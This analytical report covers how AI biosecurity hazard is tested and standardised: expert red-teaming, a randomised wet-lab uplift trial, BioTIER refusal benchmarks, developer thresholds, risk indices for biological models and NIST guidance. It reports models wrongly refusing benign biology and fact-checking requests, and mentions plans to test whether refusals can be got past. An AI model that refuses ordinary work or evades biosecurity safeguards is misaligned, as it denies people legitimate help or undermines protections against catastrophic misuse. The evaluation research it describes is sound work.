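In red-teaming, a virologist or biosecurity expert questions the model at length, asking for the kind of help an attacker would want and following up on weak answers, and then writes an assessment or rates the conversations. The expert may notice things that a fixed question set misses, such as an idea in the model's answers that nobody had asked about, or several unremarkable answers that add up to a useful plan.

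The test produces an expert's judgement, which is hard to apply to the novice the test is about. The expert has knowledge the novice lacks, and so may get more out of the model. The expert may also underrate the model, because answers that seem obvious to a virologist could save a beginner weeks.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, offers the one good comparison so far of experts' expectations with what beginners did. It surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. They were asked how many novices in a trial would complete three laboratory tasks, before the results were known. The median virologist expected 30% of novices with internet access to succeed, and 40% of those who also had AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters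 came closer, with 8% and 16%. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists are worse judges than other people. It is better evidence that specialists can badly misjudge how useful a model would be, and red-teaming depends on that judgment.

A red team that finds nothing may also have missed something. Ackerman and colleagues point out that evaluation works only if evaluators are at least as good as attackers at spotting malicious uses, and that attackers may have stronger motives to look. The weight of a clean report therefore depends on the evaluators' hours, access and expertise. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, which would be a weak basis for saying that no one could find more.

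### The randomised wet-lab trial

A reader commenting on SecureBio's post asked how anyone would prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at structured tests. Researchers try to answer this directly with uplift studies, in which they give some volunteers a model and others only ordinary sources, set both groups the same task, and compare their success. Most published studies have used written tasks, such as planning a protocol, because laboratory work is slow and expensive.

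*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attended 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and worked on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

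Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Staff assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

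The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, funded the trial. The Forum said that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings, and that this review would determine whether and when they were published. Hong and colleagues report that each funder had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. Readers may still worry that an industry body helped pay for a result that was fairly favourable to its members. The researchers registered their main measure early, which is a good protection against bias.

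Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On most other measures the AI group did slightly better. In cell culture, the task most people managed, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which falls just short of conventional significance. When Hong and colleagues split the work into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, counts 16 of 17.)

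Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main result has the same upper end by coincidence.

### Why a null result leaves room for a large effect

Nine successes in total are very little to go on. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual two-sided 5% level:

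n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. If p₁ is 6.6% and p₂ is 22%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.233 / 0.0237, or about 77 people per group, which is the size of the trial. The models would have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the increase. If they had doubled it, to about 13%, the chance would have been only about 28%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which lowers the detectable rate from 22% to about 20%. Their own calculation similarly gives the trial a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

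The trial was this weak because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The actual base rate was much lower, so the same number of people produced far less information.

Once a trial's results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to what they rule out than the power calculation, which describes what the trial could be expected to find before it started. Here the interval is also somewhat tighter. Its upper end corresponds to a success rate of about 17% (2.62 times 6.6%), so a rise to 22% no longer fits the data well. But the interval still includes everything from models that cut novices' success by three-quarters to models that multiply it by more than two and a half. That range includes the effect the researchers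 planned for, a little more than a doubling. A regulator therefore could not take the trial as proof that the models gave no real help, or cite the 1.4 as proof that they did.

Some of the trial's conditions made the work easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate, so nobody had to carry out the whole process. But they could work only during their sessions and had just four hours of training in using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although troubleshooting often depends on what a sample looks like. Heavier users did no better, so it isn't clear that more practice would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

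According to the METR post, a trial like this measures a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. It could understate what a patient attacker would achieve, and it applies only to novices. Trials with teams of experts would be more relevant to the worst outcomes but harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. The trial also took place at a single site, so it does not show how much results would vary between laboratories, which an accreditation body would want to know about any method.

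Four frontier models also came out while the trial was running, and every model the participants used is now at least a year old. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the results of quicker benchmarks correctly. It says that staffing is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year.

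Even a precise trial of laboratory skill would not show how much that skill raises risk, which so far has been estimated only by judgement. Parry and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. If a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put it at 0.7%. So the respondents thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would more than double the risk. These estimates are a useful summary of informed opinion, but nobody can check them.

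### Safeguard tests

Safeguard tests measure whether a model refuses to help. SecureBio's BioTIER contains 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates, who approved each one by consensus over three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues sort the prompts into three groups: 249 cover the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for everyone; 149 cover research with both good and bad uses, which models should answer only for vetted scientists; and 144 cover harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary. Each model receives two percentages, one for how often it refuses the prompts it should refuse and one for how often it answers the prompts it should answer.

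SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. The share of prompts that models refused when they should have ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all refused less than half. The models differed much less on harmless biology, where many answered every prompt and none answered fewer than 75%.

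A refusal rate measures how often a model withholds help, not how much help it could give. Many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller, and some may know too little for their answers to matter. A highly capable model that refuses almost everything is as hazardous as it was before its developer added the refusals, though they reduce the risk for as long as they work. BioTIER does not yet test whether a determined user could get past a model's refusals, or how useful its answers are when it does respond. SecureBio plans to add both tests.

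The results also change without warning. Over the three months in which SecureBio finished the work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter outside the model. Refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell, and those of Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. By the end of that period, an evaluator's report from the start would have been out of date for the models whose refusals had changed, even though their names had not.

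The test also depends on a judgement about where danger begins. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were usually close to the boundary. SecureBio reasonably treats these refusals as errors of judgement, but another panel of specialists might have drawn the line elsewhere and counted some of them as correct.

### Developers' thresholds

A developer with all these results must still decide whether they amount to a dangerous level of capability. The large companies publish thresholds for this decision, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three of them. All three cover chemical as well as biological weapons.

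| Developer | Whom the model would help | What the help must amount to (lower threshold) | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly" helping them make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Significant help to expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the whole process alone |
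| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None published |

The lower thresholds have much in common, and Anterola and colleagues think companies could agree on a single one in principle. But an evaluator could not apply the three in the same way. OpenAI's has an explicit baseline, and the control group in the Hong trial, which had the internet but no AI, was fairly close to it. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, which no test measures. None of the three includes a number, so an evaluator could not tell from the wording whether success multiplied by 1.4 would count as "significant" or "meaningful".

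Anthropic has had trouble applying the wording of its own thresholds. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, says it is "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" the lower threshold. It also says that many existing models already give the "significant help" described in the upper threshold, if that phrase is read literally. Anthropic considers the literal reading a poor match for the risk it has in mind, and says it will probably revise the text. Its policy also no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. An outside evaluator asked to confirm Anthropic's judgement would therefore have no fixed criterion to check it against.

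Anterola and colleagues would prefer a common minimum based on expected harm. For each route to an attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

Expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm if it does. The model's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it, scaled by how freely people can access the model. The researchers estimate this for cyberattacks, using many assumptions that they label as illustrative. They give no estimate for biology because the evidence is too thin to support one.

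The Hong trial provides some evidence about P, but only for novices and some of the steps, and with a wide interval. Benchmarks help estimate P only if someone knows how a score translates into success in the laboratory, and the trial suggests that the relation is weak for beginners. Safeguard tests provide some evidence about access. None of the four kinds of test measures how many people would try, or how much harm they would do.

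### Whether the tests are good enough for precaution

Many people who know these weaknesses think the tests are good enough to act on. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model had crossed the company's threshold. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its lower threshold but treated the model as if it did. Epoch AI was sceptical about what the benchmarks show but still judged that Anthropic was largely justified. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws against the use of AI to make biological weapons, citing models that outperform virologists on many questions.

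The argument for safeguards doesn't depend on measuring hazard. It requires only that the tests can no longer rule out serious help, and that an outbreak would be far worse than some unnecessary safeguards. The argument is stronger because safeguards can take months to build, as the METR post notes, so a company that waits for a trial to prove danger will have none ready. The post recommends building and testing safeguards early, and deciding beforehand which results would make them compulsory.

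Precautions seem to burden ordinary users little, since models rarely refuse BioTIER's harmless prompts. The burden is greater for people who work close to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. When Turner asked AI agents to fact-check his review, he met refusals from nearly every model he tried and went back to checking by hand. A cruder safeguard would stop users such as biosecurity researchers.

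This is a sound basis for a developer's own decision, and I think it is hard to argue with while the tests stay as they are.

A rule that triggers safeguards whenever a model beats the experts is less useful for certification. Certification has to separate models that pass from models that fail, and this rule gives every leading model the same result. It could still sort smaller developers' models, many of which may score below the experts.

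Precaution also works best when a developer can reverse its decision. The METR post limits its advice to releases that are meaningfully reversible, where the developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial goes badly. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it has to decide on the evidence available at the time of release.

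## Why models trained on biological data are harder to test

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025) that academic researchers build many of the models trained on biological data, and that academic norms favour publishing a model's code and weights. An evaluator may therefore have only one chance to influence what happens to a model. Evaluators also have little past work to draw on. When the paper was written, nobody outside the developers had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on genetic sequences or protein structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, had signed a commitment to evaluate their systems before release, but it did not define which capabilities to look for.

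### A sequence instead of an answer

A virologist can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it would help someone. A biological model returns a sequence, a structure or a numerical score, and reading a new sequence does not reveal whether the protein it encodes will work. Pannu and colleagues write that researchers currently have to make the design and test it in laboratory glassware or in living organisms to find out. Testing a potentially harmful design could itself cause an accident. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* concludes that it would probably be too dangerous and costly to red-team a model by designing a new virus and measuring how severe a disease it causes. Such a test would also produce new knowledge about biological weapons, which GovAI considers more problematic than reproducing what is already known.

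Evaluators usually have no refusals to test either, because a typical biological model doesn't converse with users and returns an output for any valid input. The user's purpose is often hard to infer from the input. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against a virus but could also be used to improve the virus's own ability to bind to cells. Zakaria (2026), a researcher at RAND Europe, argues in the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that existing governance frameworks rely on content filters and refusals because they were designed with language models in mind.

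Safeguards for biological models mostly belong to the service around the model. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The paper describes developers who offer a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests without obtaining the model itself. The developer can then check who the users are, screen their requests and look for unusual patterns of use. An evaluator could test these safeguards, but the results would not apply to a downloaded copy of the model, because its owner could remove any safeguards.

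Tests of biological models also need to study more skilled users. Carter and Butchello point out that not everyone can use openly published models, because running one and getting meaningful results takes computing power and technical expertise. A trial with novices, like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of language models, would therefore miss most of the people who could do something dangerous with a biological model. A skilled user benefits mainly from fewer rounds of trial and error, so an uplift study would have to count the experiments saved. If the capability were harmful, a control group would have to carry out those experiments.

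Agents, which plan and carry out complex workflows on their own, may reduce the skill people need to use biological models. If an agent and a model together have capabilities that neither shows alone, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, an evaluator has to choose which agent to test the model with. A finding that only specialists can use a model might become outdated when a better agent appears, even if the model has not changed.

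### Predictors, stand-ins and missing data

Since evaluators can't make and test dangerous designs, they need substitutes, the cheapest of which is a computational test. Pannu and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, the large genomic model Hopkins mentioned, adapted ProteinGym for their biosecurity evaluation. ProteinGym is an existing benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins. It works for models that score or rank known variants, because it already contains laboratory measurements to compare their predictions with. For a design that nobody has made, an evaluator would need another program to predict whether it works.

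Suppose a model designs 1,000 proteins to have some harmless property, and 10 of them would work in the laboratory. One evaluator uses a predictor that passes 90% of the working designs and 10% of the rest. It passes 9 designs that work and 99 that don't, so the evaluator reports 108 promising designs. Another evaluator uses a stricter predictor that passes 60% of the working designs and 1% of the rest. It passes 6 that work and about 10 that don't, so this evaluator reports 16. Both evaluators tested the same model carefully, but their results differ almost sevenfold.

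Evaluators could correct for this if they knew the predictors' error rates, but someone would have to measure those rates in the laboratory for the property in question. If the property were harmful, that would mean doing the experiments the evaluators wanted to avoid. A predictor that was accurate about harmful properties would also be a hazard itself. Carter and Butchello include tools that predict pathogen properties among the eight types whose misuse developers should consider.

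Biologists have similar trouble measuring how well models perform in ordinary science. *Benchmarking and Evaluation of AI Models in Biology* (Fahsbender, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of experts in imaging, proteins and genomics, held by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. The participants considered the lack of standard benchmarks a significant barrier. Biological datasets tend to be small and noisy, and differences in instruments or reagents can hide a real effect. Evaluators also often struggle to trace which data went into training, so they may not notice that it included test data. Research also concentrates on well-known genes, which is a more serious problem for a hazard test, because a benchmark built from published data is least informative about unusual designs, and these may matter most for hazard.

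Tests can use harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. Pannu and colleagues describe these "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which the US government has asked researchers to develop, and say that an ideal proxy would accurately measure the capability of concern while minimising the risk of an accident. RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers used AI models to design entirely new viruses that infect bacteria and not humans. As a proxy, this gives much stronger evidence of design ability than a computer's prediction, because the viruses existed and worked.

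The experiment does not show that a model could do the same for a virus that infects people. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that the work raised concern about similar approaches to small viruses with pandemic potential, but only the dangerous experiment would show how well the result transfers. A model might do better on the stand-in than on the real target, for instance if its training data contained more examples of the stand-in. It might also fail on a badly chosen stand-in and succeed on the target.

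The last substitute is to check what the model did not learn. Pannu and colleagues list excluding worrying data from training among the safeguards under consideration, citing Evo 2. An evaluator could examine the developer's list of training data, which requires the developer's cooperation, and then test whether the model performs poorly on the excluded organisms. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the US government require more transparency about biological training data.

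A poor score on the excluded organisms is good evidence about the model as released, but it doesn't show what the model could do after more training. Carter and Butchello note that anyone with the full model and enough computing power can develop it further without oversight. Excluding data can also make a proxy test misleading. If a developer removes data on human viruses but keeps data on viruses of bacteria, the model may do very well on a proxy test that uses the harmless bacterial viruses, and an evaluator who ran only that test would overestimate the hazard. An evaluator who also tested the model on human viruses would have two conflicting results and no agreed rule for combining them.

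Some test materials are sensitive. Microsoft tested whether the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders could recognise sequences that AI tools had altered. The team judged that some of the data and tools it had made for the study could be misused, so, according to Carter and Butchello, Microsoft released them under tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. An evaluator of biological models may have to protect its test as carefully as developers protect a model, while still letting an accreditation assessor examine the test.

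### Which capabilities to test for

Pannu and colleagues base their list of capabilities on decades of debate about dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. They take the experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment under the US government's 2024 policy on such research and match each one to an emerging AI capability. Nine outcomes are in a general category, which includes making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Four more concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to start with those. They acknowledge that biosafety practice usually gives more attention to common, smaller accidents, but they argue that a spreading disease can do far more harm than a toxin, whose effects are self-limiting.

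The list names capabilities rather than particular pathogens. Pannu and colleagues concede that pathogen lists give clear boundaries and are easy to follow, but argue that such lists cannot anticipate new threats and may give false reassurance. This is a sound argument about threats, but listing capabilities makes the evaluator's job harder. Two assessors can readily agree on whether a pathogen is on a list, but they may not agree on whether a model can "enhance" transmissibility, because the word does not specify by how much or with what success rate.

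Pannu and colleagues call the capabilities they list generic. They say governments and developers must turn them into standardised tests, with thresholds and consequences fixed in advance, or evaluations may be "overly subjective and inconsistent". Most of these capabilities are also forecasts. Of the examples the paper gave in 2025, researchers had fully achieved and experimentally validated only one, the design of viral variants that escape existing immunity. An evaluator could therefore expect many models to fail most of the tests, a result Pannu and colleagues say would be very informative.

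Evaluators would first have to agree on which models to test. Bloomfield, Pannu and others had already proposed evaluating models before release in a 2024 *Science* article, *AI and biosecurity: the need for governance*. The later paper uses that article's definition of a biological model as one trained on substantial quantities of biological data or capable of meaningfully manipulating them. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* uses a narrower definition, covering only models trained on substantial biological data other than ordinary language. A general-purpose model good at operating biological tools could count under the first definition but not the second.

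Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require biosecurity evaluations of high-risk systems before release. They propose a federal framework for advanced models and automated laboratories that, alone or in combination, exceed set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. Including combinations is a sensible way to account for AI agents. But a computing threshold could miss some risky models, because training data can make a smaller model more worrying, as Hopkins points out, and developers can build many biological tools with modest computing power and open data, as Zakaria notes.

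### Rating tools without running them

Some researchers would assess tools without testing them. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, advised the British government to rely on assessments that draw on the scientific literature and consultation. GovAI similarly suggests that governments regularly survey published evidence of dangerous capabilities. This avoids dangerous experiments and needs no access to the model. But a survey finds only what someone has studied and published, so it could miss a dangerous capability that no one has looked for. Fahsbender and colleagues note that scientists under-report negative results, so the literature may make tools look more capable than they are.

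CLTR and RAND Europe applied the approach in their *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025. Zakaria describes six steps. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, then searched for tools and found 1,131. It shortlisted 57 and mapped features such as their release dates and countries of origin. It then rated each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

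RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) "Red", the level of high concern, and 15 (26%) "Amber". The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria adds that more than 60% of the Red tools, so at least eight, are open source. The 23% applies only to these 57, which the team had selected as leading tools. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131, though the team scored only the 57. The score also includes availability, which makes it closer to a measure of risk than of hazard. Publishing a model's weights could presumably raise its score without changing what the model can do.

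Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including computational tests, and it looks well suited to that. RAND is developing an observatory that will update the ratings. A language model will do the preliminary screening, and experts will then review the results. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, "without functioning as a safety certificate".

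NTI's paper relies on self-rating from the start. Carter and Butchello say that a good assessment needs knowledge of weapons development and of likely attackers, which many developers lack. They therefore offer a simpler guide, which they developed through interviews and a workshop in September 2025. A developer reads misuse scenarios for its type of tool, adapted from the index, and judges how far the tool could bring them about. Three other factors can raise the rating: the model uses new experimental data, it can produce designs unlike anything documented, or it works across many kinds of organism. The result is one of four levels:

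- Level 4 (high): a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants.
- Level 3 (medium): a model that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus to escape existing immunity, and probably would not work for other viruses.
- Level 2 (low): a broad model trained on diverse sequences from across life, with no experimental validation.
- Level 1 (very low): a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules.

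The level determines who may use the tool. Anyone may download a level 1 model. At level 2, only identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation should get the full model. Level 3 users must also have a reason to use it, and level 4 users must have a specific project that requires it. If the developer offers only an API, the requirements drop by one level, so anyone may use a level 2 model that way. A developer that wrongly rated a level 3 tool as level 2 would therefore open its API to everyone.

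Broad applicability is supposed to raise a model's rating, yet in the examples the broad model is at level 2 and the narrow gene-therapy model at level 3. Carter and Butchello presumably give more weight to the narrow model's direct connection with immune escape, but another rater could reasonably weigh the two factors differently. Counting experimental validation is sensible, but a developer that skips it may get a lower rating for an equally capable model. If another laboratory later validated the model's designs, the rating should rise, but users might already have the weights by then. Carter and Butchello say that best practice for assigning risk levels does not exist yet and that their guidance is a starting point.

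### Whether two raters would agree

Accreditation would require different evaluators to apply the same criteria in much the same way. The table below compares the proposals. No one has yet tested the judgements in its last column.

| Proposal | What the rater judges | Who rates | Evidence | Would two raters agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pannu and colleagues | Capabilities matched to types of dual-use research | Developers and governments | Standardised tests that someone has yet to write | Probably, once the tests and thresholds exist |
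| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | High-risk models and automated laboratories, alone or combined | Evaluators working to a federal body's standards | Pre-release evaluations and red-teaming | Depends on the standards |
| GovAI; Smith and colleagues | Signs of dangerous capability in existing tools | Governments, with expert advice | Published research and, for Smith and colleagues, consultation | On what a paper reports, usually; on what it implies, less often |
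| Global Risk Index (Zakaria) | Misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability | The CLTR and RAND Europe team | A scoring rubric applied to 57 tools | Unknown |
| Carter and Butchello | One of four risk levels | The tool's developer, ideally with biosecurity experts | Misuse scenarios, three risk factors and examples | Likely for levels 1 and 4, doubtful for 2 and 3 |

Researchers have a standard way to measure agreement between raters, Cohen's kappa:

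κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two raters who assigned the index's three ratings at random, in the same proportions as the team, would agree on about 38% of tools (0.23² + 0.26² + 0.51²). If two real raters agreed on 70%, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 0.52. That is only about half of the possible improvement on chance, so 70% agreement could still be too weak to support decisions about individual tools.

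Zakaria's presentation does not report how many people scored each tool or how often they agreed. CLTR and RAND Europe could measure agreement cheaply by having two groups score the same 57 tools separately. Outsiders could not do this because the index does not disclose which tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Keeping the names private is understandable, since a public list of the Red tools would show a would-be attacker which tools to look for.

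## What NIST and the formal standards bodies have issued

A test becomes a standard when an organisation has the authority to define it, update it and persuade others to use it. In the United States the obvious candidate is NIST, whose AI centre would write the biosecurity standards under the Johns Hopkins proposal. Elsewhere the candidates are the international bodies ISO and IEC, or their European counterparts. All of these organisations have worked on AI in recent years, and several of their documents would help an evaluator work carefully. But none of the documents provides a test of biological hazard, so evaluators would still have to devise their own.

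### NIST's guidance

In October 2024 NIST's centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, asked the public how to assess and reduce the dangers of AI models built for chemistry and biology. In a comment to NIST the following March, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) defined biological models as those that can aid the "analysis, prediction, or generation of biological sequences, structures, or functions". This definition depends on what a model can do, not on its training data, so it might include a chatbot that helps a scientist interpret a genetic sequence. Narrower definitions count only models trained on substantial biological data. NIST does not appear to have issued guidance on chemical and biological models as a class since its request, so the choice between definitions is still open.

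The March comment concerned a broader document, AI 800-1, a set of voluntary practices for developers to keep their models from being misused. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January, after more than 70 experts had commented. According to NIST, the main additions included an appendix on existing ways to evaluate models. Appendix D deals with chemical and biological misuse and Appendix E with cyberattacks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to put more detail into Appendix D.

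NIST describes the contents of Appendix D as "considerations", which a developer can take into account in many ways, but an accreditation body needs a defined procedure that an assessor can watch a laboratory carry out. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance in the month the second draft appeared. NIST's list of the centre's announcements includes no final version of the guidance; its newest entry covers the centre's evaluation of a DeepSeek model in April 2026.

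AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in January 2026, is closer to what an evaluator does. It covers automated benchmarks for language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. According to Smith (2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*), NIST wants evaluators to first document the capability they mean to measure and how they will use the measurement. In biology, an evaluator would have to choose between measuring "knowledge of virology" and "ability to help a novice cause harm". A question set can support a claim about the first, but a claim about the second needs further evidence.

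The draft's general advice also leaves out much of biological testing. NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suited to subjective judgements or evaluations that involve people. The advice therefore applies to question sets but not to expert red-teaming or laboratory trials with novices. Because the draft covers only language models, it also excludes models that produce biological sequences.

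A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains its distinction between benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model's own inconsistency. For generalised accuracy, the choice of questions adds more. NIST favours a family of regression models for estimating both, but basic statistics is enough to show the difference. Let pᵢ be the chance that a model answers question i correctly, and suppose that it makes K attempts at each of n questions:

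SE (benchmark) = √( mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nK )

SE (generalised) = √( [variance of pᵢ + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K] / n )

Suppose a model always gets 30 of 100 virology questions right, always gets 42 wrong and has an even chance on the other 28. Its expected score is 44%. With one attempt at each question, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 for generalised accuracy. Ten attempts reduce the error on benchmark accuracy to 0.8 points, but the error on generalised accuracy falls only to 4.3, because repeating the same questions gives little information about how the model would do on others.

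An evaluator accredited only to report a score on a named question set could quote the smaller error, while one that claimed to measure a model's knowledge of virology would have to quote the larger. Neither error includes the uncertainty in inferring hazard from knowledge, which more attempts or more questions would not reduce.

NIST's most recent evaluation framework, the draft AI 200-2, gives evaluators even more freedom. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out four stages by which an organisation can design its own assessment instead of relying on a one-size-fits-all test. This makes sense for a hospital and a bank choosing software for different purposes, but two evaluators of biological AI could both follow the framework correctly and build tests whose results no one could compare.

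### Testing that NIST buys, arranges or hosts

NIST has also sought outside expertise in biology. In October 2025 Signature Science (2025), a consulting firm owned by the Southwest Research Institute, announced that the centre had selected it to develop benchmarks of models' chemical and biological capabilities and safety. The work covers specialised biological models as well as general-purpose ones. The firm also offers red-teaming by threat experts and controlled laboratory studies of how much a model helps a novice.

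The arrangement is a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms of future orders but does not commit NIST to place any. Orders are capped at $3 million. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices cost $1.9 million, so one trial of that size would leave $1.1 million for all other chemical and biological tests. Question sets would cost much less, but they are the kind of evidence the field already has most of.

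Pre-release testing gives the centre access that private evaluators often lack. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Edwards reports that the centre renegotiated the older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Under the newer agreements, government staff can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, with help from an interagency task force of experts. Two joint exercises with the British AI institute in late 2024 covered biology and other subjects. All five developers take part voluntarily, so the centre can examine their models but cannot require changes.

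After more than 40 evaluations, the centre's staff probably know a good deal about what works, and they may have an informal method for biology that is better than anything published. But private laboratories could not seek accreditation for that method without knowing what it is.

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme in which it acts as a neutral host for data that nobody else can see (NIST, 2026). An organisation submits a dataset and a task, a developer submits a model, and NIST runs the test and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. NIST hopes eventually to host hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified data.

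The programme started with three tests and results for one model. The tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The genomics task therefore measures scientific usefulness, not potential for harm. In the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easily it can add them, so a hazardous biology test is likely to be a low priority.

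### DualChem

The closest thing to a government hazard benchmark is DualChem, which covers chemistry. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, published it 20 months after signing a research agreement with NIST's centre in February 2025. The government chose to start with chemistry, and its experts helped set the benchmark's scope and question categories. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions written by chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees. The questions could equally come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm.

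Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. If those tasks resembled the benchmark's questions, the best models did considerably better alone than people did with a model's help, which suggests that users did not make full use of the models. Hong and colleagues' volunteers, who had to do physical laboratory work, may have had the same difficulty.

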